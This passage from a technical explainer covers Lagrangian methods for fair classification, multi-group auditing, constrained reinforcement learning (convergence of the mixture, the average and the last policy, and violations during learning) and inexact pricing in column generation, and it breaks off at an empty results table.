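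### Fairness by reweighting

For a mixture of classifiers Q and a limit k, let γₖ(Q) be the restricted quantity, measured on the training data, and cₖ its largest permitted value. Demographic parity gives two limits per group, because a group's approval rate may be neither too far above the overall rate nor too far below it. The penalised error, or Lagrangian, is

> L(Q, λ) = error(Q) + Σ λₖ (γₖ(Q) − cₖ)

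Training lowers this value, and the coordinator raises it by choosing multipliers that add up to at most B. It keeps a score θₖ for each limit, starting at 0, and sets

> λₖ = B exp(θₖ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(θⱼ))

After each round, it adds η(γₖ − cₖ) to the score, where γₖ is now the value for the newest classifier and η is the step size. The 1 in the denominator is the spare weight from the general method.

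The best-response oracle is a cost-sensitive classification algorithm, which takes separate penalties for approving and rejecting each person. A wrong decision has a penalty of 1. Demographic parity adds λₐ/pₐ − Σλ to the penalty for approving a member of group a. Here pₐ is the group's share of the data, λₐ is its multiplier for an approval rate that is too high minus its multiplier for one that is too low, and Σλ is the sum of λₐ over all groups.

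Suppose half of a bank's applicants live in the city and half in the country. A classifier approves 60% of city applicants and 40% of rural ones, so each rate is 10 points from the overall rate of 50%. If the tolerance is zero and the multipliers for these two violations are both 0.3, approving an applicant adds 0.6 to the training loss for that applicant if they live in the city and subtracts 0.6 if they live in the country.

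| Applicant | Cost of rejecting | Cost of approving | Label and weight for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| City, would repay | 1 | 0.6 | Approve, 0.4 |
| City, would default | 0 | 1.6 | Reject, 1.6 |
| Rural, would repay | 1 | −0.6 | Approve, 1.6 |
| Rural, would default | 0 | 0.4 | Reject, 0.4 |

Only the difference between the two costs matters, so any training algorithm that accepts weighted examples will work. At these multipliers, the classifier's penalised error is 10% + 3% + 3% = 16%. A second classifier with an error of 16% and no gap ties with it, as Fast and Slow did at 0.75. If both multipliers rise above 0.5, approving a city applicant who would repay has a higher cost than rejecting one, so the label in the first row flips.

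After each round, the algorithm averages the classifiers and the multipliers so far and makes two checks. It trains one more classifier at the average multipliers to see how far the penalised error could fall. It also calculates how far the mixture's penalised error would rise if the whole cap B were on the most violated limit, or if all multipliers were zero when no limit is violated. It stops when neither change exceeds ν, which takes at most

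> 4ρ²B² log(|K| + 1) / ν²

rounds with η = ν/(2ρ²B). Here ρ is the largest amount by which any single classifier can violate a limit, and |K| is the number of limits. The mixture's training error is then within 2ν of the best fair mixture's, and it exceeds each limit by at most (1 + 2ν)/B.

For demographic parity between two groups, |K| is 4 and ρ is at most 2. Setting B = 20 and ν = 0.01 guarantees an error within 2 points of the optimum and violations of at most 5.1 points, after at most 103 million rounds. A bank could not train that many classifiers, so the method is practical only if the stopping test succeeds much sooner.

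The guarantee for new data is weaker. The uncertainty about a group's approval rate typically shrinks with the square root of the number of training examples from that group, so it is ten times as large for a group of 100 as for a group of 10,000. Agarwal and colleagues reduce the optimisation error to about the size of this statistical error, so the bound on the number of rounds grows with the square of the size of the data set.

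### The 2018 results

The tests used four data sets to predict high income for 48,842 adults, reoffending for 7,918 defendants in the COMPAS data, bar exam results for 20,649 law students, and prestigious jobs for 60,420 people in a Dutch census. The protected attribute was gender or race, and one version of the income data combined them into four groups. Logistic regression and boosted decision trees served as oracles, although neither is guaranteed to find the best classifier.

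The three competing methods are simpler. One changes the weights of the training examples once, before training. Another relabels examples near the decision boundary and trains again. The third adjusts a finished classifier's outputs separately for each group, so it needs each applicant's group to make a decision.

On the test data, the new method matched or beat the other three methods, within statistical uncertainty. One-off reweighting often left large gaps between groups, and relabelling often produced classifiers that were worse than others on both error and fairness. Adjusting the outputs removed the gaps but sometimes increased the error. Most of the methods made the predictions much fairer with little loss of accuracy, except on the Dutch census, where the error rose the most.

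### Groups that nobody listed

Separate limits on race and gender do not protect every combination of the two. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) describe a population divided evenly by race and gender, in which a classifier approves only black men and white women. It approves half of each race and half of each gender, but no black women.

They therefore set a limit for every group in a large family, such as all combinations of protected attributes:

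> group's share of the population × |group's rate − overall rate| ≤ γ

For black women, the left side is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The first factor, the group's share of the population, is necessary because no one can reliably estimate the rate of a tiny group, but it also weakens the protection for small groups. Setting γ = 0.025 allows a group with 5% of the population to have a rate 50 percentage points from the average. The family of groups also needs some structure, because otherwise any imperfect classifier would be unfair to the group of people it misclassifies.

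Such a family is usually too large to check group by group, so Kearns and colleagues turn the check into a learning problem. If a classifier is unfair to some group, membership in that group helps predict the classifier's decisions. In the example, predicting rejection for black women and approval for everyone else is right 75% of the time, while guessing is right half the time. An auditor can therefore train a second model to predict the decisions from the protected attributes alone, and the rule it learns describes an unfairly treated group.

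The reverse also holds, so auditing is about as hard as this kind of learning. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm exists for the worst case, even for simple combinations of attributes, but ordinary learning algorithms often work in practice.

The auditor finds the most violated constraint, as constraint generation requires. Benders decomposition would add that constraint to a master problem and solve it again, but Kearns and colleagues use no master problem. In each round, the auditor assigns the whole multiplier cap C to the worst group, and the learner trains against the average of the auditor's choices. A group that was the worst in 30 of 100 rounds therefore has a multiplier of 0.3C.

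One version of the algorithm adds random noise to the learner's accumulated losses before each training run and provably finishes in polynomial time. With 1,994 examples, an accuracy of 0.1 and a failure probability of 5%, the formula for the number of rounds gives about 6.6 million, and each round needs many training runs. Kearns and colleagues instead used fictitious play in their experiment, in which each side gives its best response to the other side's average so far. Each round then takes only one training run per side, but the proof of convergence gives no useful limit on the number of rounds.

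The experiment trained classifiers to predict which of 1,994 US communities were among the 30% with the most violent crime. The fairness limits applied to false positive rates, and the auditor searched all groups that a linear rule over 18 race-related attributes could define. Error and unfairness oscillated at first, and most runs had roughly settled after 8,000 rounds. The results ranged from 21% error with no measured unfairness to 12% error with an unfairness of 0.025. Always predicting low crime gives 30% error.

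These figures come from the training data, and the auditor was a simple regression, so "no unfairness" means only that the regression found none. The search still seems worthwhile because, according to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), later experiments found that common fairness methods often satisfy the limits for single attributes while treating groups defined by combinations of those attributes very unequally.

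### Fair shares in sequential decisions

Eaton and colleagues use the auditor in reinforcement learning, where they call it a regulator. Each state belongs to one or more groups, for example a neighbourhood with certain demographics that receives disaster relief. Reward earned in a state counts towards all of its groups. The policy must maximise total reward while giving every group at least a minimum reward.

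A group's multiplier λ gives more weight to rewards in that group's states. The learner trains on r(s, a) × (1 + the sum of the multipliers of the groups that contain s), which is an ordinary reward. A team can also directly maximise the lowest reward that any group gets. Every group then gets at least as much as it would under any policy that gives all groups the same reward.

The regulator must randomise its choice of group, so it adds noise to the rewards recorded so far. In a small decision process, it can add noise for every state. The proof of convergence then requires a number of rounds proportional to the sixth power of the number of states. With ten states, a cap of 25 and a permitted error of 0.1, this is about 2 trillion rounds. In a large process, the regulator adds noise only at a few states, chosen so that any two groups differ on at least one of them. For groups defined by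 combinations of d attributes, d states are enough.

The experiment used fictitious play to train an agent that moves between nodes on a small network. The agent earns 0.1 per step at nodes with one or two links, 0.2 at the single node with three links, and 0.3 at better-connected nodes. Without limits, it goes to a well-connected node and stays there. When each of these three groups had to contribute an average of at least 0.04 per step, the mixture met the requirement after a few rounds. If we ignore travel, the agent then spends 40% of its time at the poorest nodes and 20% at the middle one, which lowers its average reward from 0.3 to 0.2.

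The test shows that the game between learner and regulator can work for policies. But it used only three groups, which did not overlap, so a regulator could have checked them one by one. It gives little evidence of how well the method handles the huge numbers of overlapping groups it was designed for.

### Constraints that count people

An approval rate is calculated by counting approvals, so a small change in a network's weights usually leaves it the same and occasionally changes the decision about one person. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and gradient training cannot use it. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming access to an oracle.

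Developers often replace the count of approvals with a continuous function such as the hinge, max(0, 1 + score), where a positive score means approval. Suppose 5 of 100 applicants have a score of 3 and the others have scores below −1. The true approval rate is 5%, but the hinge gives (5 × 4)/100 = 20%. Under a limit of 10%, training would push the approval rate down even though it already meets the limit.

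Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, use the hinge only where they need a gradient. The coordinator only has to know how large each violation is, so it can work with the true counts. With λ₀ for the weight on the error and λᵢ for the weight on limit i, the two sides optimise different functions:

> classifier: minimise λ₀ × error + Σ λᵢ × (hinge violation of i)
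>
> coordinator: maximise Σ λᵢ × (true violation of i)

The weights, including λ₀, sum to one. In the example above, the true rate is below the limit, so the coordinator shifts weight back to the error.

Because one side's gain is no longer the other's loss, the usual equilibrium is computationally intractable in general. Cotter and colleagues use a weaker one, in which the classifier side could not have done better on average with any single fixed model, and the coordinator could not have done better with any rule for swapping its choices, such as moving all the weight it ever put on the first limit to the second. The final mixture draws each round's model with a probability proportional to λ₀ in that round, because a high λ₀ indicates that the limits held.

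This mixture approximately meets the true limits. Its error is guaranteed to be at most slightly higher than that of the best model that meets the stricter hinge limits, and it may be lower. With m limits, ruling out swaps makes the number of rounds grow with (m + 1) ln(m + 1) instead of ln(m + 1), which is 11 times as many for ten limits.

A mixture of thousands of models is impractical to store, so Cotter and colleagues finish by solving the master problem of column generation over the models from all rounds. This leaves a mixture of at most m + 1 models.

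They tested the method on public data and on tasks at Google. The table gives the test error and the largest violation on the test data, separated by a slash, in percentage points. A negative violation means the constraint is met with slack. Both constrained methods use the small mixture.

| Task | No limits | Hinge on both sides | True counts for the coordinator | Last method's violation in training |
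|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 9.4 / 1.5 | 9.5 / −0.3 | 9.5 / 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Adult income | 14.3 / 5.6 | 14.4 / 0.3 | 14.3 / 5.6 | 1.8 |
| COMPAS | 31.1 / 10.8 | 36.8 / 2.8 | 31.7 / 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Matching business records | 15.2 / 23.6 | 25.4 / 2.8 | 19.8 / 9.0 | 0.0 |
| Recognising map searches | 31.0 / 3.2 | 31.2 / 3.1 | 30.0 / 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Filtering search results | 27.6 / 32.3 | 33.7 / −0.1 | 32.4 / 1.3 | 0.0 |

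Using the true counts gave a lower error than the hinge in five of the six tasks, most clearly on COMPAS and the business records. However, it broke the limits on the test data in all six, and its violations were larger than the hinge's in four. The hinge is overly strict, which may have provided a safety margin. A simpler version, in which the coordinator does not guard against swaps, has no guarantee, but its test violations were smaller than the full method's in four tasks.

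### More than two outcomes

*A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026) extends the algorithm of Agarwal and colleagues to predictions with several possible labels, none of which has to be the favourable one. Its version of demographic parity requires every group to receive each label at the same rate. With two groups and five labels, demographic parity requires 20 inequalities and equalized odds requires 100. The bound on the number of rounds depends on the logarithm of the number of inequalities, so going from 8 inequalities, as with two labels, to 100 only about doubles the bound.

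The method can also enforce several definitions of fairness at once, but these can conflict. Suppose 70% of city applicants and 50% of rural applicants would repay a loan, and a classifier approves 90% of those who would repay and 10% of the others in both groups. It satisfies equalized odds but not demographic parity, because it approves 66% of city applicants and 50% of rural ones. To satisfy both exactly, it would have to approve applicants who would repay at the same rate as those who wouldn't, which would make its predictions useless. The classifier's accuracy therefore depends on how far the tolerances let it deviate from each definition.

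Boubekraoui and colleagues compared the method with six others on seven multi-class and three binary data sets, all of them tables rather than images or text. They report that it outperformed the others and, in the best case, improved fairness by 92%, without reducing accuracy.

### Fair in training, unfair on new data

In five of the six tasks in the table from Cotter and colleagues, the method with true counts had practically no violations in training, but its violations reached as high as 9 points on new data. Most of these models had at most a few thousand parameters, and larger networks can do worse. In *FIFA*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers on CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities' faces. The difference between training and test data was more than ten times as large for equalized odds as for the error rate.

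One reason is that a large network can classify every training example correctly. Every group then has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0%, so equalized odds holds and every multiplier can fall to zero. At that point, constrained training is the same as ordinary training. The network will still make mistakes on new data, and it will probably make more of them in groups with few training examples.

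Deng and colleagues change the loss instead of the multipliers. Their loss requires the correct label to outscore the others by a larger margin for rarer classes and groups, which keeps the decision boundary further from them. The basic margin is proportional to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of examples in the class, adjusted for how evenly they are spread over the groups. Dividing n by 16 therefore doubles the margin. Developers can add an extra margin for the smaller groups. Combined with an existing fair-training algorithm, this loss made classifiers significantly fairer on new data in several data sets.

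Holding back some data for the coordinator would address the same problem more directly, because the multipliers would then respond to violations on examples the network has not memorised. But small groups have few examples to hold back.

### The objection to randomised classifiers

A mixture of classifiers can treat identical people differently. If the bank mixes its two classifiers equally, any applicant on whom they disagree has a 50% chance of getting the loan. Two people with the same income and history may get different answers, and someone who was turned down could apply again and succeed. The group limits don't prevent this because they only restrict averages.

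One reply is that a mixture gives identical applicants identical chances. *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (Bechavod, Jung and Wu, 2022) uses a definition of fairness that requires similar people to have similar probabilities of approval. By this standard, a single classifier can be less fair than a mixture. With a fixed cutoff at a credit score of 650, an applicant with 649 is always rejected and one with 651 is always approved. If the bank instead picks the cutoff uniformly at random between 600 and 700, their chances of approval differ by only 2 percentage points.

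This reply works better for a mixture of many classifiers than for the small mixtures that are practical to store. With two classifiers at equal weights, an applicant's chance can only be 0, 50% or 100%, so similar applicants' chances can still differ by 50 points. The reply also doesn't help an applicant who wants a reason for the decision, because the reason may be the random draw.

It is hard to put a number on how similar two people are, so Bechavod and colleagues use an auditor who doesn't have to. The auditor looks at a small batch of decisions and names one pair of people that the policy treated too differently, if there is one. Over T batches, the number of batches with such a pair grows only about as fast as √T. The number of extra mistakes, compared with the best policy that is fair in every batch, grows at about the same rate.

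The bank could also draw one classifier and use it for everyone. Identical applicants would then get the same answer, but the bank would have a 50% chance of drawing the classifier with the 20-point gap.

Agarwal and colleagues accept that a single classifier is sometimes preferable, even if it is less accurate or breaks the limits slightly. They suggest training one at each point of a grid of multipliers and picking the best compromise. In their tests, this sometimes failed to reach the smallest gaps on the training data, but it performed almost as well as the mixture on new data. The grid has one dimension for demographic parity between two groups. With four groups, it has three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds, and they judged that searching it would take too much computation.

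## Which policy can be deployed: the mixture, the average or the last one?

As the tie between Fast and Slow showed, the team can find the right multipliers and still not have a policy to deploy. Operations researchers call the missing step primal recovery, because they call the original problem the primal. They usually do it by averaging the subproblem's answers. This is easy when each answer is a list of quantities to produce or ship, but there are several ways to average neural policies, and not all of them work.

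### Averaging the subproblem's answers

The dual function typically has a kink at its optimum, where the best solution is a weighted average of several subproblem solutions. The subgradient method can build such an average as it runs. *Primal convergence from dual subgradient methods for convex optimization* (Gustavsson, Patriksson and Strömberg, 2014) calls the resulting sequence of averages an ergodic sequence. Shor, and later Larsson and Liu, proved for linear programmes that suitable averages converge to an optimal solution. Larsson, Patriksson and Strömberg extended the result to convex problems in 1999.

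The main step of the proof is short. Each update raises the multiplier by at least the step size α times the violation. Adding up T rounds with equal steps and weights gives

> average violation ≤ (λ after T rounds − λ at the start) / (αT)

If the multiplier stays bounded, the right side falls to zero as the number of rounds grows. In the earlier subgradient run, λ started at 0 with a step of 0.1 and reached 0.8 after 100 rounds, so the bound is 0.08. Training returned Fast 51 times and Slow 49 times. The average reward is 7.06, and the average cost is 4.08, which exceeds the limit by exactly the 0.08 that the bound allows.

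This mixture slightly breaks the limit after any number of rounds because λ started below the range where it settled. If the team starts λ at 1.2, the right side is negative and the mixture always meets the limit. A team that cares more about the limit than the reward should start with a high λ.

The early results held only as the number of rounds went to infinity. *Approximate Primal Solutions and Rate Analysis in Dual Subgradient Methods* (Nedić and Ozdaglar, 2007) uses a constant step and bounds both the violation and the objective after every round, so a planner knows when to stop. The analysis needs the Slater condition to keep the multipliers bounded. For the robot, a similar calculation gives a lower bound of 7 − 0.8 = 6.2 on the average reward in the run from λ = 0. Cutting the step to 0.01 raises this bound to 6.92, but the violation takes about ten times as many rounds to fall to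 the same level.

Equal weights give the first policies as much influence as the latest ones, although the first multipliers were probably poor. In the robot example, leaving out the first two rounds makes the mixture of 100 rounds exactly even. Gustavsson and colleagues prove convergence for weighting rules that give later solutions more influence, and these rules perform clearly better than the older ones on traffic-routing problems on networks.

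Barahona and Anbil (2000), in *The volume algorithm*, also favour recent solutions. After each round, the new average combines the old average with the latest solution. They describe the method as a fast approximation of Dantzig–Wolfe decomposition, and report good results on large linear programmes from problems such as choosing where to build plants. It is faster because it doesn't solve a master problem for the mixing weights, but this makes the weights less precise. If the latest solution always gets a weight of 10%, the robot's average cost ends up varying between about 3.8 and 4.2, while column generation finds the even mixture as soon as it has both policies.

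### Three ways to average policies

The first way is to deploy the mixture policy, which draws Fast or Slow at the start of each episode. Its expected cost is 4, but half of its episodes cost 8. Lu and colleagues object to deploying mixtures because storing every policy from a long run takes a lot of memory, and because any one policy in the mixture may break the limits badly. Column generation largely avoids the memory problem because its master problem produces small mixtures. The risk of breaking the limits remains, and it is more serious if the team draws a policy once and installs it on every robot.

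The second way is a single stochastic policy with the averaged occupancy measure. It has the same expected reward and cost as the mixture, but individual episodes can differ. Suppose each episode has four crossings. The Fast policy rushes at every crossing, with a reward of 2.5 and a cost of 2 each time. The Slow policy waits at every crossing, with a reward of 1 and no cost each time. The single policy tosses a coin at each crossing to decide whether to rush or wait.

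| Cost of an episode | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Single stochastic policy | 6% | 25% | 38% | 25% | 6% |

The single policy exceeds the limit in 31% of episodes instead of 50%, and it rarely reaches 8. This improvement comes from the independent coin tosses, and the limit on expected cost does not guarantee it. A policy that can change its behaviour halfway may also do things that neither Fast nor Slow would do.

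To find this policy, the team has to weight each policy's action in a state by how often that policy reaches the state. Suppose Fast reaches a certain junction in every episode and always turns left, while Slow reaches it in one episode in ten and always turns right. The single policy must turn left there 91% of the time, not 50%. If there are too many states for a table, the team could record episodes of the mixture and train one network to predict the action from the state. A perfect fit would reproduce the averaged occupancy measure, but small errors can lead the robot into states that the recordings do not cover.

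The third way, averaging the weights of the networks, has no such guarantee because a network's behaviour is not linear in its weights. For example, a network that multiplies its input by two weights in turn outputs its input unchanged when both weights are 1 or both are −1. The average of these two networks has weights of 0, so its output is always 0.

*ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) tested averaging on a problem with two states, where an agent earns a reward for one of its two actions but may take that action at most half the time. When the policy was a table of probabilities, its average over training converged to the right answer, although the policy kept oscillating. When the policy was a neural network, the average of its weights did not converge.

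### When errors cancel

Averages also hide what happens during training. If the robot learns on a real warehouse floor, each policy it tries on the way can cause collisions. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, compare two ways of counting violations over K episodes, where Cₖ is the expected cost of the policy in episode k:

> ordinary count: Σ (Cₖ − L)
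>
> strict count: Σ max(0, Cₖ − L)

In the ordinary count, slack in one episode makes up for a violation in another. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) call this error cancellation in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, and note that driving very carefully in the next episode does not undo a crash. A robot that alternates between Fast and Slow has violations of 4 and −4, so after 100 episodes its ordinary count is 0 and its strict count is 200. The reward differences cancel too, because Fast earns 3 more than the constrained optimum and Slow earns 3 less. Müller and colleagues point out that such an algorithm can have zero regret in the ordinary sense while being unsafe in every second episode.

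The strict count still uses expected costs, so a policy that tosses a coin at each crossing has a strict count of zero even though nearly a third of its episodes exceed the limit.

Efroni and colleagues studied agents that must learn the transition probabilities, rewards and costs as they go. One group of algorithms solves a linear programme in every episode, using optimistic estimates from the data so far. They proved that the strict counts for both reward and violations grow only as √K for this group. They could bound only the ordinary counts for the Lagrangian methods, which need less computation and are closer to what developers use, and they left open whether a stronger guarantee was possible.

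Müller and colleagues gave the first positive answer for an efficient method that updates the policy and the multipliers together. Their strict counts grow at most as K^0.93. The average violation per episode therefore goes to zero, but halving the bound takes more than 10,000 times as many episodes.

Their simulations used a small random problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode. The ordinary method kept breaking the limit throughout the run. A larger step size made it oscillate faster, but no step size made the swings smaller. The new method's swings shrank over time, but the researchers chose its settings by trial and error because the benefit would have taken many more episodes to appear with the theorem's settings.

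### Making the last policy converge

If the last policy converges, the team doesn't need a mixture or an average. Controllers such as PID can damp the oscillation, but they don't come with a proof that the last policy approaches the constrained optimum. Two changes to the basic updates do have such proofs, at least for small problems.

One is regularisation, which Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, analyse. They add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy's actions are, and a penalty that pulls the multiplier towards zero. Both have the same strength τ. With a step size η, the multiplier update becomes

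> λ ← max(0, (1 − ητ)λ + η(C − L))

The regularised problem has exactly one solution, and the updates spiral in towards it. This solution differs slightly from that of the original problem, because the multiplier stops moving only when C − L equals τλ, which leaves the policy slightly over the limit. For the robot with τ = 0.1, the expected cost settles at about 4.07. Ding, Wei and colleagues remove the remaining violation by training with a slightly tighter limit.

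A smaller τ also reduces the error but slows convergence. To bring both the reward and the violation within ε of their targets, the method needs on the order of 1/ε⁶ rounds, which is a million for ε = 0.1, ignoring constants. The bound proved by Müller and colleagues, which covers several limits at once, is on the order of 1/ε¹⁰ rounds, or ten billion for the same ε.

The other change is optimism, in which each side replaces the current gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one, as a guess at where the other side is heading. In the earlier example, the policy gradually changes its share of Fast. If the policy and the multiplier update simultaneously with steps of 0.05, starting from a cost of 4 and a multiplier of 0.5, ordinary updates produce wider and wider swings. Optimistic updates take the cost up to 5.9 and down to 3.1, and each later swing is less than half as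 large as the one before.

Ding, Wei and colleagues prove that an optimistic method reduces its error by a constant factor per round, far faster than regularisation does. The proof requires that all optimal policies visit any given state equally often and that every state can be a starting state. The factor depends on the problem, and Lu and colleagues note that the constants behind it can be unbounded.

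Moskovitz and colleagues brought optimistic updates to deep reinforcement learning. They prove that making only one side's updates optimistic is not always enough, so changing the multiplier update but not the training algorithm may fail. In their method, ReLOAD, the agent keeps a copy of its previous value network because the current and previous gradients have to come from the same samples.

ReLOAD was also tested on tasks chosen because they make ordinary methods oscillate. In one, a simulated two-legged robot must walk while keeping its height below a limit. The average over several training runs looked stable, but single runs jumped between walking upright, which breaks the limit, and lying on the ground, which earns little reward. With ReLOAD, the robot learned to walk on its knees. Each method was scored by its reward minus a penalty for exceeding the limit, and ReLOAD finished with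 a better score than PID control, a fixed multiplier and the ordinary update on all five tasks. The convergence proof covers updates to the occupancy measure but not to a neural network's weights.

### The augmented Lagrangian

Lu and colleagues use the augmented Lagrangian instead, which removes the kink by adding a quadratic penalty. For one cost limit, the subproblem is to maximise

> R − (β/2) × max(0, C − L + λ/β)²

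where β sets the strength of the penalty. The classical method then updates the multiplier with β as the step size:

> λ ← max(0, λ + β(C − L))

For small changes in the policy, the penalty acts like a multiplier of λ + β(C − L), which rises with the violation. The robot's best policy makes this multiplier equal 0.75, because Fast gains 0.75 in reward per unit of cost. Suppose β is 0.75 and λ starts at 0. The first solution must have C − L = 1, so its cost is 5 and its reward is 7.75. The update then sets λ to 0.75. The second solution must have C − L = 0, so it is the even randomisation, with a cost of 4 and a reward of 7.

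Solving the problem exactly twice is enough, and the second solution is the policy to deploy. With the plain Lagrangian at λ = 0.75, every mix of Fast and Slow was equally good, but here the even mix is best. Lu and colleagues' version moves the multiplier half as far each time, so the cost would go from 5 to 4.5 to 4.25 and so on.

The penalty also helps a team that can only use deterministic policies. In the first subproblem, Fast scores 10 − 6 = 4, Slow scores 4 and Medium scores 6, so training would return Medium. This is the best single policy, and training could not select it using a multiplier alone.

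The subproblem is harder than ordinary training, though, because the penalty depends on the policy's total expected cost. Before each policy update, Lu and colleagues therefore measure the current cost, calculate the effective multiplier λ + β(C − L), or zero if this is negative, and subtract that multiple of each step's cost from that step's reward. Algorithms such as PPO can then update the policy as usual.

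They prove that the last policy is within ε of the optimum, in both reward and violation, after on the order of 1/ε² rounds. Each round is a training run, and the required accuracy increases from round to round. The method needs on the order of 1/ε⁶ gradient evaluations in total. This is the same order as for regularisation, but the proof covers several limits.

The guarantee extends to policies that use a fixed list of features instead of a table, but only if the features can represent the required policies almost perfectly. The permitted error is of order ε¹⁶ (the paper prints 1/ε¹⁶, which looks like a slip). For ε = 0.1, this is 10⁻¹⁶, about the rounding error of double-precision arithmetic. There is no proof for neural networks, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

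In a small grid world, the augmented Lagrangian and regularisation both converged smoothly. ReLOAD oscillated rapidly at first and then converged, while the method by Müller and colleagues did not reach the optimal policy. Larger tests used three simulated robots that had to run forwards without exceeding a speed limit. The table gives the final policies' average return and, after the slash, their average cost minus the limit of 25, so a negative number means that they stayed below the limit on average. SPMA is a newer policy-gradient algorithm.

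| Method | Ant | Half-cheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented Lagrangian with SPMA | 3,202 / −2.7 | 2,933 / −0.7 | 1,687 / −6.1 |
| Augmented Lagrangian with PPO | 3,043 / 2.4 | 2,934 / −7.1 | 1,644 / −9.9 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3,224 / −5.0 | 3,010 / −7.7 | 1,675 / −6.6 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 3,011 / −11.3 | 2,686 / 6.2 | 1,683 / 3.9 |

Lu and colleagues describe the results as comparable to the baselines. The cleanest comparison is between the two rows that use PPO, where PPO-Lagrangian had a higher return and stayed below the limit on all three robots. With only five runs per method, the differences are mostly within the uncertainty. Constrained Policy Optimization was the least reliable, with one half-cheetah run at 69 above the limit.

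The experiments also used only ten policy updates per subproblem, which falls far short of the exact solutions in the robot example. The case for the augmented Lagrangian is therefore that it has a proof for small problems and little downside in practice, not that it trains better policies.

### Violations during learning

A method whose last policy converges can still break the limit many times before converging. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, reduce these violations by combining regularisation with a safety margin, which means the agent trains with a tighter limit than the real one. Ignoring a slowly growing logarithmic factor, the margin shrinks in proportion to t^(−1/6), where t is the number of episodes so far.

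Earlier methods also used margins, but their proofs compared the sum of all margins with the sum of all errors, so a large margin in one episode could offset a violation in another. The strict count does not allow this. Zuo and colleagues therefore make the margin shrink no faster than any of the errors it has to cover, which come from unfinished optimisation, limited data and the regularisation itself. After some point, the margin exceeds the total error in every episode, so violations stop.

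The table compares how the strict counts grow over T episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Method | Reward shortfall | Violations | Last policy converges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier methods without last-policy convergence | T^0.5 | T^0.5 | No |
| Müller and colleagues | T^0.93 | T^0.93 | Yes |
| Best earlier method with last-policy convergence | T^0.86 | T^0.86 | Yes |
| Zuo and colleagues | T^0.83 | Nearly constant | Yes |

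The margin reduces the agent's reward. The average reward shortfall per episode falls as T^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as many episodes.

A "nearly constant" violation can also still be large. At first, the margin may be so large that no policy can meet the tightened limit. For the robot, this happens when the margin is above 4, because even Slow has only 4 units of slack. The proof assumes the worst possible violation in each of these early episodes, and their number grows with at least the ninth power of the episode length. For episodes of five steps, that factor alone is about two million. Müller and colleagues explain that some violations are unavoidable, because an agent that knows nothing about its surroundings can only find out that an action is unsafe by trying it.

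Zuo and colleagues tested the method on random problems with 20 states, five actions and five steps per episode. It kept violations near zero, while the two comparison methods oscillated and kept accumulating violations. With a fixed limit, it earned slightly less reward than the better of the two. But the researchers multiplied the margin by 10⁻⁵ because the theoretical value was too conservative, so the results are weak evidence about the margin in the proof. A team would have to find a workable margin by trial, which would cause violations if the trials were run on a real robot.

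## Do the guarantees survive inexact training and mismeasured costs?

Most of the convergence proofs so far assume that training finds the best policy at every multiplier, that the coordinator knows each policy's true cost, and that some policy meets all the limits. Any of these assumptions can fail with neural networks. Older results in optimisation cover each failure separately. Small training errors do limited damage, but an error in the measured costs can let a policy exceed the limit without any warning.

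### When training falls short of the best policy

Suppose each training run returns a policy whose penalised value is within ε of the best. The policy's line, R + λ(L − C), still never rises above the dual function, but at the current multiplier it can lie up to ε below it. The slope of such a line is called an ε-subgradient. The earlier inequality for the subgradient method then changes in one place:

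> (new λ − λ*)² ≤ (λ − λ*)² − 2α(d(λ) − d* − ε) + α²g²

Adding this up over many rounds shows that, on average, d(λ) exceeds its minimum by at most αg²/2 + ε. The errors therefore don't accumulate, and a similar calculation shows that they lower the mixture's guaranteed reward by at most ε.

The cost limit is even better protected. The earlier bound on the average violation, the change in λ divided by αT, holds for any sequence of policies as long as λ stays bounded. λ stays bounded in the robot example because, once it exceeds (6 + ε)/4, Slow's penalised value is more than 10 + ε, while a policy that breaks the limit scores at most 10. Training must then return a policy below the limit, so λ falls. Poor training therefore lowers the reward but does not by itself push the average cost above the limit.

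The team may not notice the lost reward, though. Suppose training returns Medium whenever Medium is within 2 of the best. With a step of 0.1, λ goes from 0 to 0.4 to 0.8 as before. At 0.8, training returns Medium, whose cost is exactly at the limit, so λ stops changing. The run appears to have converged with a reward of 6, although 7 was possible.

### Stopping without a certificate

Column generation also relies on the oracle to decide when to stop. As the earlier example with Medium showed, an oracle that misses Fast can end the run early with a false upper bound. The result is worse if the team starts with Slow and training returns Slow again. The method then stops at a reward of 4 and reports it as optimal, although 7 is possible.

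Operations researchers routinely use inexact pricing, with an exact algorithm as a safeguard. A reposted forum answer, *solving pricing problem heuristically* (2019), explains that in vehicle routing they often try heuristics first and run the exact algorithm only when the heuristics find nothing more. In the example, one exact run would return Fast, and the method would then reach 7.

*Reinforcement Learning for Solving the Pricing Problem in Column Generation* (Abouelrous, Bliek and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the exact check. The problem is to serve every customer within a time window, using vehicles of limited capacity. Each column is a route, and because the aim is to minimise, a route helps if its reduced cost is negative. A neural network builds the routes one customer at a time. Its training took at most three and a half hours and used reinforcement learning on random pricing problems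 with artificial multipliers. The method stops when the network finds no route with a negative reduced cost.

The comparison method was a dynamic-programming heuristic limited to 30 seconds per pricing problem and one hour in total. A positive number in the second column means the network's solution was worse.

| Customers | Network's objective relative to the heuristic's | Rounds, network | Rounds, heuristic |
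|---|---|---|---|
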